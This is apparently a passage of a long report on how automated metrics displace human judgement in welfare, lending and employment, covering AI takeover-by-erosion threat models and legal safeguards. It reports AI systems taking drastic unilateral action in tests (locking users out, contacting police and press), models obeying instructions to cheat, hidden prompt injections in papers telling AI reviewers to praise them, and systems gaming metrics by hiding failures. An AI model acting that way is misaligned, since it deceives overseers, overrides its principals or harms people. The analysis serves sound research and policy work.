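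Capital is a late sign of trouble at a bank. A bank first makes bad loans, then earns less, and only later writes off enough to reduce its capital. Supervisors could have acted earlier on other evidence, but the Government Accountability Office found that they did not do so consistently. The same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023. Its capital ratio left out large losses on bonds. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank and had not forced it to fix them.

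### What rules catch and what discretion catches

The best argument for rules applies even when officials are diligent and honest. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning government that makes the best choice each day can end up with a worse result than one bound by a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. Once people have built houses there, the kindest policy is to build dams to protect them, and people build there because they expect this. If the government could commit itself never to build dams, people would not build there. Likewise, bankers who expect a supervisor to give them time will take risks they would avoid if closure were certain.

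Rules also treat like cases alike and leave no room for favours. A wrong rule tends to be wrong in the same way for everybody, which makes its errors easier to undo. One declaration about averaging in the Amato case undid hundreds of thousands of debts. If caseworkers had made the same number of mistakes for different reasons, each person would have had to win a separate appeal.

The argument for discretion is that a rule can respond only to what it measures. An official can find out that a jobseeker was in hospital, and a bank examiner can read the loan files before any loss appears in the accounts. Discretion also lets an organisation act on an unforeseen problem without waiting months or years for a new rule.

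The three sources of drift therefore call for different protections. When conditions change, a person close to the case has the best chance of noticing. Malawi's drought index did not account for the new maize farmers were growing, and the capital ratio did not reflect the fall in the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds.

People can game a published threshold, and an examiner who checks what is behind the number makes that harder. But people can also influence the examiner, as Keating did, and an automatic trigger is much less vulnerable to that.

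Neither a rule nor an official's discretion is a reliable check on a flaw that was there from the beginning. The software applies the flaw to everyone, and a caseworker may excuse people without asking why they keep needing to be excused. Income averaging ended in Australia because somebody outside the department could challenge the method itself in a court that the department could not ignore.

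## Does more capable AI remove the check or supply a new one?

Robodebt ended under pressure from courts, lawyers and reporters, who were using human judgement. If AI systems learn to do most of that work, organisations could remove human judgement from these outside checks as well as from front-line decisions. But they could also use those systems to read every letter a claimant sends, which an agency with a backlog rarely manages.

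### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the pessimistic case. The hypothesis is that people gradually lose influence over institutions as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
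2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI could replace people in most of these roles, which would weaken both kinds of influence.
4. Competition rewards organisations that replace people.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying.
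6. Therefore people could become unable to direct resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The second premise applies most directly to caseworkers. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their owners control them successfully, would not defy authority out of conviction. They also wouldn't take bribes, so a government could have good reasons to prefer them. The nearest real-world parallel is the rentier state, which gets income from sources such as oil and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states tend to be less responsive to the public.

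The welfare cases support the second premise, though officials' consciences were a weak check and the need for their labour was a stronger one. Before Robodebt, the Australian department's compliance officers did not have to refuse to pursue weak cases, because they had no time to reach them.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run entirely by people have committed atrocities, but they argue that the harm had some limit because those states still needed a population to work and fight for them.

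### A metric, an actuator and competition

All of this requires only a metric, an actuator (something that carries out the action) and competition that rewards organisations for leaving people out of decisions, not a machine that seeks power.

Suppose two groups of lenders use the same credit score. In one group, a person reviews every refusal. In the other, the software refuses applicants by itself, and the money saved lets those lenders grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% for the first group. The groups start with equal shares of the market. After 15 years, the lenders without review handle two-thirds of all applications, and after 50 years they handle 91%. Most refusals no longer get human review, even though no lender changed its policy and no program tried to gain anything.

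*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* looks for a common pattern in proxy failures across biological and social systems. The pattern can arise without intent, as with the peacock's tail. If peahens prefer long tails because long tails usually go with good health, tails can evolve well past the length that helps a peacock survive.

The lending example depends on review costing a lender more than it saves. If courts made lenders pay for every wrongful refusal, lenders that review decisions could outgrow those that don't, and review would spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) similarly predicts that poorly controlled AI will be bad business in many settings, and cites self-driving cars, where Waymo outlasted rivals with worse safety records.

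That reply works best when a mistake is visible and the company has to pay for it, as with a car crash. It works less well for a slightly inflated rent, because the tenant can't see the error and the landlord profits from it.

Competition also explains less about welfare agencies, which don't compete for customers. Michigan and Australia automated to recover money. Kulveit and colleagues expect budgets and rivalry between states to push governments in the same direction. Budget pressure is easy to find in the cases, but the effect of rivalry between states is largely a prediction.

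### Getting what we can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He suggested that machine learning would increase our ability to "get what we can measure" and so could cause a slow-moving catastrophe. In one of his examples, a police force can measure complaints and people's reported sense of security more easily than it can measure safety. A system that optimizes hard for those numbers may at first prevent crime, but could eventually get better numbers by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints.

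In the discussion of his post, Christiano explained that people could probably build systems whose results looked acceptable on video, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for a human being, so the dashboard could fail even if a conscientious person checked it every day.

Unlike gradual disempowerment, Christiano's scenario describes what might happen if people failed at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. He thought it more likely that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every system did what its owner asked. Their claim is more ambitious, and it relies much more on competition because faulty machines can't explain the loss of control.

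### What the 2026 papers argue and what they test

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) considers how a ruler can lose power while still signing every decision. Chinese emperors had the final say but couldn't read everything their provinces sent them. Under the Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved it. Niu compares the eunuchs to search systems that select the documents an AI model reads, and the secretaries to AI models that write fluent drafts. Approving a draft is much quicker than rejecting it, because rejecting it means redoing the work.

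Niu argues for this from history and analogy, then tests a narrower claim, that AI failures become less visible to the public as governments put more services online. Using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, Niu compares each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether a public database, built mainly from news reports, recorded any AI failure there the next year. A 0.1 rise on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure.

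That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A second method gives a clearer result but can use only six of the countries. Niu accepts that governments with more online services may simply be safer. The database also includes failures at private companies, and it is unclear why better online tax forms would reduce news coverage of those.

Niu also suggests that Robodebt's automation shielded ministers from the suffering it caused, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. But a manual office would have produced far fewer complaints, and ministers kept the scheme running for years after the press reported that debts were wrong.

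Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines a future in which AI can do most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to focus on visible crises and neglect slower, larger risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems that rank information by the attention it attracts will make this worse. Sahoo expects that governments will then delegate more decisions so that they can react quickly, and that their staff will lose the skill to question the results.

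An equation represents that loss of skill. If C is the institution's capacity to challenge its AI systems and D is the share of decisions it delegates, next year's capacity is C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09). The 0.09 applies only in years when staff don't use their capacity. An institution that delegates everything therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 6% left after 15 years. In the simulations, the institution passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions about the rates.

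Sahoo treats the decline at every rate tested as a robust finding. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. The permanent decline is therefore largely an assumption.

The paper's only check against real data uses US federal budgets and involves no AI. The paper reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86% of federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. The government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentage can't be right.

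Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have much better data in *Who's in Charge?*, though on individuals, not institutions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

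However, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Developers train models on human ratings, so a model could learn to encourage dependence because people reward it. That would be a closed loop with approval as its metric. Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards.

### Objections to the argument

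Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued against Christiano's scenario on the grounds that halfway states are unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse problems such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection on the forum LessWrong in 2025. He doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could cheaply make each system do what its user wanted, and he was more worried about a few people using AI to seize power.

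Jan Kulveit replied to objections of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people who accept the problem in one system often assume that another will solve it, without asking what keeps the second system under control. For example, they might expect the state to tax AI companies and share the money among people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that those people would then depend on the state, which would no longer need their taxes.

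This shows that a remedy can cause problems elsewhere, but not that every remedy fails. Voters could still use AI advisers to understand a budget or organise against a bad law. The better reply to Shulman and Greenblatt is that AI helps people correct a metric only if the people in charge want it corrected. The department behind Robodebt ignored good advice for years, and it could have ignored a more capable AI adviser too.

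Others may object that earlier machines also displaced workers, yet most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over particular tasks and left people with work the machines couldn't do, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly every mental task. This is a forecast, and the argument is much weaker if people keep a large share of the work.

### Can a language model do the interpreting?

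Older software that applies a threshold records only that a claimant missed an appointment. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can also read the claimant's letter about their son in hospital, check that the dates match, and request the discharge note. If it can do this reliably for 20,000 people a week, automation might give claimants more individual attention than they got from an overworked office.

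Some organisations already use AI for parts of this job. In January 2025 The Guardian reported that Britain's welfare department, which receives more than 20,000 letters a day, was using software to read claimants' letters and identify people who might urgently need help. Staff would have to read a sample of the letters the software didn't flag to know how well it works, because an urgent letter it misses may leave no trace.

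Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested something closer to the adviser's phone call in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. The AI seems to have been better at drawing out useful information, perhaps because it kept to the important questions and never hurried.

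A 2025 evaluation by Britain's Home Office found that using AI to summarise asylum interviews saved staff about 23 minutes a case. However, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial. An official who reads only the summary can't tell whether it omits a detail that would have changed her mind.

### How models judge legal cases

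In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether he seemed sympathetic. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make the model decide more like the judges by changing its prompts.

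*Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a newer model, GPT-5, in a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time.

This is good news for anyone who worries about judges favouring people they like, since a defendant's charm shouldn't decide an appeal. But a model that follows the law so strictly would probably have done badly in the Dutch childcare scandal, where even the highest court for such cases long accepted the tax office's harsh reading of the law. The model would probably have demanded repayment too, when the families needed somebody to ask whether a reading with such results could be right.

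Models can also name a different winner when asked about the same case again, which a claimant would find hard to accept. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked three leading models the same 500 questions based on real court cases. Even when set to be as consistent as possible, the models gave different winners on different attempts for between about a tenth and a half of the questions, depending on the model. Newer models may be steadier, and human judges disagree too. An agency can at least ask a model the same question 20 times, which it can't easily do with a judge, and send the unstable cases to a person.

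### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

An agency might try to catch errors by having several models judge each claim and a person review every disagreement. Suppose three models judge the same 100,000 claims and each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about 100 claims, and the reviewer can catch the other errors. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on 10,000 claims, and the reviewer will see none of these because the models never disagree.

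Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had chosen at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

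Shared errors are easier to undo once somebody finds them, as with income averaging. But they may go unnoticed because they don't produce the disagreement that would reveal them.

### How people manipulate an AI reviewer

People have already begun to write for AI readers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions for AI readers, such as to give only a positive review. Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny type that a human reader would miss. Some of the researchers defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by having AI do their reviews.

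Applicants can gain an advantage without cheating. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates who used the judging model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

In a welfare office, the effect could resemble what the Ombudsman found in Australia, where the outcome depended largely on how well jobseekers argued their case. A chatbot might help somebody with poor English explain her illness, but it could also help somebody with no illness write a convincing letter. Once enough people do that, the letter stops being good evidence, and the agency has replaced one proxy, attendance, with another, a persuasive explanation. An adviser can check the claim better by telephoning the hospital, and a model can do so by requesting the records,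 if the agency lets it.

### Reading the case and refusing the order

Language models could perform some of the five functions of human judgement much better than others.

| What people did | What a language model could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Made exceptions | Read a claimant's explanation and propose excusing her | Permission to depart from the usual rule |
| Discounted bad readings | Compare the metric with letters and other records | Evidence from outside the metric |
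| Slowed action | Very little, because it works as fast as the software | A limit that somebody else sets |
| Refused | Decline to impose a penalty | An owner who accepts the refusal |
| Reported the fault | Find one cause behind thousands of cases | Somebody with authority who will act |

Models could improve most on people in the last function. A model that read every case at the Allegheny hotline could notice a run of false zeros that no single worker could see. If the agency asked it to look for patterns, a model could also find the cancelled bus route that caused a third of missed appointments, even when advisers had excused everyone affected.

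Human refusal is much harder to reproduce in AI. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people and language models to report die rolls on behalf of someone who earned more for higher numbers. When that person told them to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the human agents complied, while the models usually did. Explicitly forbidding the cheating reduced it most, but a person who wants to cheat won't add that instruction.

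Models sometimes resist. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes tests in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer and an instruction to take initiative. It sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press. Anthropic warned customers to be careful with such instructions. The caution is reasonable because a model might accuse an innocent person after reading only part of a file, and a model used by thousands of offices could make the same false accusation in all of them.

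A model can recognise that an order is wrong but have no authority to oppose it. Its owner chooses its instructions, the evidence it receives and the actions it can take. If the Australian employment department had told a model to decide only whether each jobseeker had a reasonable excuse, the model could have read every medical letter correctly and still missed the question that Parliament had added. If the department had asked the same model to compare the software with the amended law, it might well have found the fault before the first unlawful cancellation.

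Human refusal also has force because people are hard to replace. When the teachers at Garfield High School refused to give the MAP test, the district couldn't quickly replace them. But an agency whose model declines to issue penalties can change the model's instructions or switch to another model the same day. Colleen Taylor's emails didn't stop Robodebt, but she could later testify about what she had seen, whereas a model's objection is lost unless somebody keeps a record of it.

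## How can the check be kept or rebuilt?

An organisation that makes or saves money with a metric has little reason to let anyone stop it. Several legislatures have therefore begun to require a person to interpret the metric's results. Most of these laws help people who have received a wrong decision, but few require the organisation to change the metric that produced it.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

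Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects their legal position or has a similarly serious effect, as when a bank refuses a loan. An organisation may still automate the decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

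Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, organisations are tempted to add an employee who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities advise in their guidelines that this counts as human involvement only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

An organisation might also try to avoid the rule by splitting the work with another company. A German bank refused a woman a loan after it received her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed little about its method and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case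 had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had to ask for an explanation from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". A score that staff follow in nearly every case is probably covered, but one they reject a third of the time may not be. The override rate could therefore determine which law applies, as well as show whether staff are using their judgement.

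Article 22 of the GDPR mainly helps people get individual decisions corrected, but a regulator can use the GDPR to demand that the metric itself be revised. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million. It also ordered the company to check regularly that its algorithms produced accurate results, and to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings of its riders.

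On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reported that a compromise text that member states were discussing appeared to drop the change.

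EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament settles its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies as written, although the negotiators could revive the change.

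### What the AI Act and the platform rules add

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. These include granting or withdrawing public benefits, judging creditworthiness, and promoting or dismissing workers, but not setting rents or petrol prices. Developers must build any system for these uses so that its overseers can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

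An overseer who can stop the whole system can respond to a pattern of errors as well as to a single case. But Article 14 does not require her to call a claimant or look for information that isn't on the screen.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June. The member states gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

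A law confined to AI can also miss the simple programs that have done much of the damage. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That would probably exclude a system like Robodebt, whose software applied fixed business rules. DEWR's *AI Transparency Statement* says that Australia's employment department does not use AI for automated decision-making, yet its software unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

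The EU's Platform Work Directive avoids this gap because it covers automated systems in general. It protects people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review. The platform must answer within two weeks. Its reviewers must have the authority to override the system, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

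The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems' decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repetition, including changing or dropping the system where appropriate. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so a courier's protection depends on what her country has enacted.

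### California's dismissal law and Australia's draft

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The worker must also receive notice that the employer relied mainly on software. The definition of an automated decision system covers attendance scores and productivity trackers.

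National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports a worker as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the worker's file that he is on protected leave, the employer can't discipline him based on that output. The law thus allows individual cases to be corrected, but it doesn't require the employer to reprogram the software to stop counting protected leave.

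The reviewer's job is also narrower under the final law than in an earlier version of the bill, which required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The reviewer may now corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used. If the timecards are wrong, she can uphold a mistaken decision without opening the worker's file.

The earlier version would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions, which would have regulated the metric itself. Lawyers' summaries of the new law do not mention such a ban. Newsom had opposed the same restriction when he vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his concern that the restriction could stop companies from using automated tools to reward high performers. The vetoed bill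 would also have covered hiring and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

According to the official digest published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law starts on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a warehouse unlawfully dismissed 300 people in a year, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the civil penalties would total $150,000. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Workers can't sue under the new law, but they may try to use an older California law that lets employees enforce the labour code. The new law doesn't define "primarily relies", but once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules.

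Australia's Digital Protections Framework is still a draft. DEWR circulated a first version in 2022 and aims to bring the current one into force in 2027. The framework would apply to all national government employment services and would cover natural justice, human rights, bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility. The department describes its approach as "principles-based" and plans to publish a monitoring register and update it once a year. The unlawful cancellations averaged about 440 a year, so hundreds could have occurred between updates.

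| Law | Position in December 2026 | Case correction | Metric revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Yes, often at the person's request | Only if a regulator or court acts |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 for benefits and employment | Yes, if the overseer overrides | Partly, since the overseer can stop the system |
| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws has passed | Yes, within two weeks of a request | Yes, after a finding of harm |
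| California's SB 947 | Starts in July 2027 | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | No |
| Digital Protections Framework | Draft | Depends on the final text | Possibly, through the yearly register |

### Limits on speed and referral to a person

The simplest safeguard an agency can adopt without a law requiring it is a weekly cap on the number of penalties its software may impose. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, or fewer than 400 a week. A cap of 400 letters a week would have cut the volume in the worst weeks of 2016 by 98% and given the department a reason to start with its strongest cases. A cap needs no judgement about individuals, so it is an easy way to follow Hartzog and colleagues' advice to preserve some inefficiency. However, it also delays correct penalties.

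Stock exchanges have tested a related safeguard, the circuit breaker, which halts trading after a sharp fall. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading when a main share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading halted. People who can anticipate a limit may change their behaviour because of it, though a jobseeker can't rush to act before a weekly cap on penalties is reached.

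Under *referral*, software decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Kristina Lång and colleagues tested something close to this in a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 80,000 women, published in 2023. Software scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest. Compared with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan, this cut the reading work by 44% and found at least as many cancers. The trial shows where a second opinion is most useful, but it did not test leaving the low-risk scans to software alone.

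Referral fails when the software produces a wrong result without any sign of uncertainty. Robodebt's calculation would give the woman in the earlier example a debt of exactly $4,550, with no indication that the figure might be wrong. An agency would do better to refer cases in which information is missing, such as every case in which the software has estimated someone's fortnightly income instead of reading it from a payslip.

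### How many cases must an auditor check?

A random audit can find errors that the software does not flag. The agency draws decisions at random, and an auditor investigates each one from the beginning by calling the claimant, reading the payslips and consulting the law. The auditor must check the decision against what the metric is supposed to measure. Australia's quality checks showed the danger of testing the software only against the agency's own business rules.

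Suppose an agency makes 20,000 automated decisions a week and usually gets 2% of them wrong. Then a change in the job market raises the error rate to 5%. An auditor who checks 200 random cases should find about four errors at the old rate and ten at the new one. Both counts will vary by chance, so the agency needs a threshold between four and ten.

An alarm set at eight errors in a batch of 200 cases has a 79% chance of detecting the rise, and a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed. Checking 300 cases per batch, with the alarm set at 11 errors, increases the chance of detection to 89% and reduces the chance of a false alarm to 4%.

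The table assumes batches of 200 and a rise in the error rate at the start of a batch.

| Invented figures | 50 checks a week | 200 checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a batch | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Decisions made meanwhile | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time between false alarms | About 19 months | About 5 months |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes. An office that makes 1,000 decisions a week would need almost as many checks to spot the same change, but it would make only 4,000 decisions in the four weeks, 200 of them wrong. Automation therefore reduces the share of decisions that must be checked but makes each week of waiting more harmful.

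If each check takes two hours, 50 checks need about three full-time staff. The agency could find problems sooner by updating a running tally after every check instead of waiting for the end of a batch. It would also find large faults much faster than small ones. In Michigan, reviewers later overturned 93% of one large group of fraud findings made by computer. At that rate, an auditor could expect to find the eighth error after about nine checks.

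American states already do something similar for ordinary unemployment benefit. Under a federal programme, investigators re-examine random samples of payments and refusals, and contact claimants and employers for evidence. But an audit can find errors only in the kinds of decision it samples, so an agency that adds a new automated penalty has to include it in the audit.

### Comparison groups and expiry dates

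An audit can't detect when a prediction causes the outcome it predicts. The bank's high interest rates, for example, caused half the defaults it had predicted. But if the bank charged the lowest rate to 1,000 borrowers chosen at random, about 40 would default instead of 80, and it would learn that its high rates had caused the other 40.

The organisation has to set up such an *untouched comparison group* from the start, because a problem may arise later without anyone suspecting it. This means deliberately treating similar people differently, which is easier to defend when a welfare office withholds penalties from a random 2% of jobseekers than when a child-protection agency would have to leave reports uninvestigated. Grimon and Mills's trial avoided the child-protection problem because people considered every family, with or without a risk score.

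An *expiry date* makes a metric lapse unless somebody justifies keeping it. If Malawi's drought index had needed fresh evidence about farming before each season, someone might have asked which type of maize the farmers were growing. But renewal may become a routine signature. Starting in 1976, American states passed "sunset" laws, 36 of them in all, under which public bodies would be abolished on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. About a dozen states later dropped or suspended the process, partly because the reviews took so much work. An agency with hundreds of metrics should probably give expiry dates only to those that impose penalties or ration essential services.

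The agency must also decide in advance what happens when a metric lapses. A late review hurts the agency if penalties stop, but hurts claimants if payments stop.

### Pauses and the power to suspend

An *automatic pause* would stop the software when too many of its decisions are overturned on appeal. Michigan's agency won only 8% of its fraud appeals while MiDAS was running. A rule that stopped new findings if the agency lost more than half of its appeals would have halted them without officials having to admit a fault. The rule should count the share of decisions overturned as well as the number of appeals, or campaigners could halt a sound system by filing thousands of weak appeals.

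But an agency can silence this alarm by making appeals difficult, as Michigan's did by leaving the phones unanswered. It can also settle complaints before they become formal appeals, as Australia's department did by recalculating a debt as zero to avoid a judgment. To keep such failures visible, Niu proposes "auditable friction", which includes recording what evidence a reviewer saw, what was left out, which options the screen offered and what happened when someone disagreed. Random audits also help, because they reach people who never appeal.

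Even a reliable warning won't stop a system if the only people who receive it want the system to continue. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 but had no power to end it. An *independent authority* would need access to the software and data, protection from the minister whose budget depends on the metric, and the right to suspend the metric during an investigation. European data protection authorities already have some of this power, since they can ban an organisation from processing personal data.

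Courts can also restore the check, but usually late. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI did not protect privacy adequately. Campaigners had gone to court in 2018, four years after the rules for SyRI took effect.

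Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to publish a justification for it and obtain approval after public review. This earlier check might have stopped income averaging, which government lawyers had doubted from the beginning. It would do less about drift that begins after approval, so it works best alongside audits and expiry dates.

### Would this bring back the old delays?

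Governments automated these decisions partly because the old process was slow, expensive and inconsistent, and safeguards could bring back all three problems. Newsom complained in his 2025 veto letter that the broader bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools. An agency that must telephone every claimant may also take so long that honest people go without money.

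The objection is strong against human review of every decision, but much weaker against most of the other safeguards. Fifty audits a week would examine 0.25% of the invented agency's decisions and delay none of them. An expiry date doesn't affect claimants until the metric lapses. Comparison groups create inconsistency, but the agency can keep them small, choose them at random and publish the reason for them.

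Caps, referral and pauses cause delay, but their designers can choose who bears it. A welfare agency can pay people automatically and require human review only before it reduces or stops a payment. Index insurance could work the same way. The insurer would pay at once when the rainfall measurement crossed the threshold, and a person would review the case if the measurement indicated no drought but a government reported that millions of people were hungry.

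Under this arrangement, people who aren't entitled to a payment will keep it for longer, as some probably did in Michigan before MiDAS. The agency will never recover some of that money, but if it recovers most of it, the loss may be small compared with the harm done by wrongful penalties. A legislature can reasonably decide that quick recovery matters more for large corporate debts than for a jobseeker's fortnightly payment.

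Some inconsistency will also return whenever reviewers can make exceptions. An agency can limit it by recording the reason for each exception and turning common reasons into rules. If three advisers excuse jobseekers because the same bus route was cancelled, the agency can excuse everyone who relied on that route without requiring them to ask.
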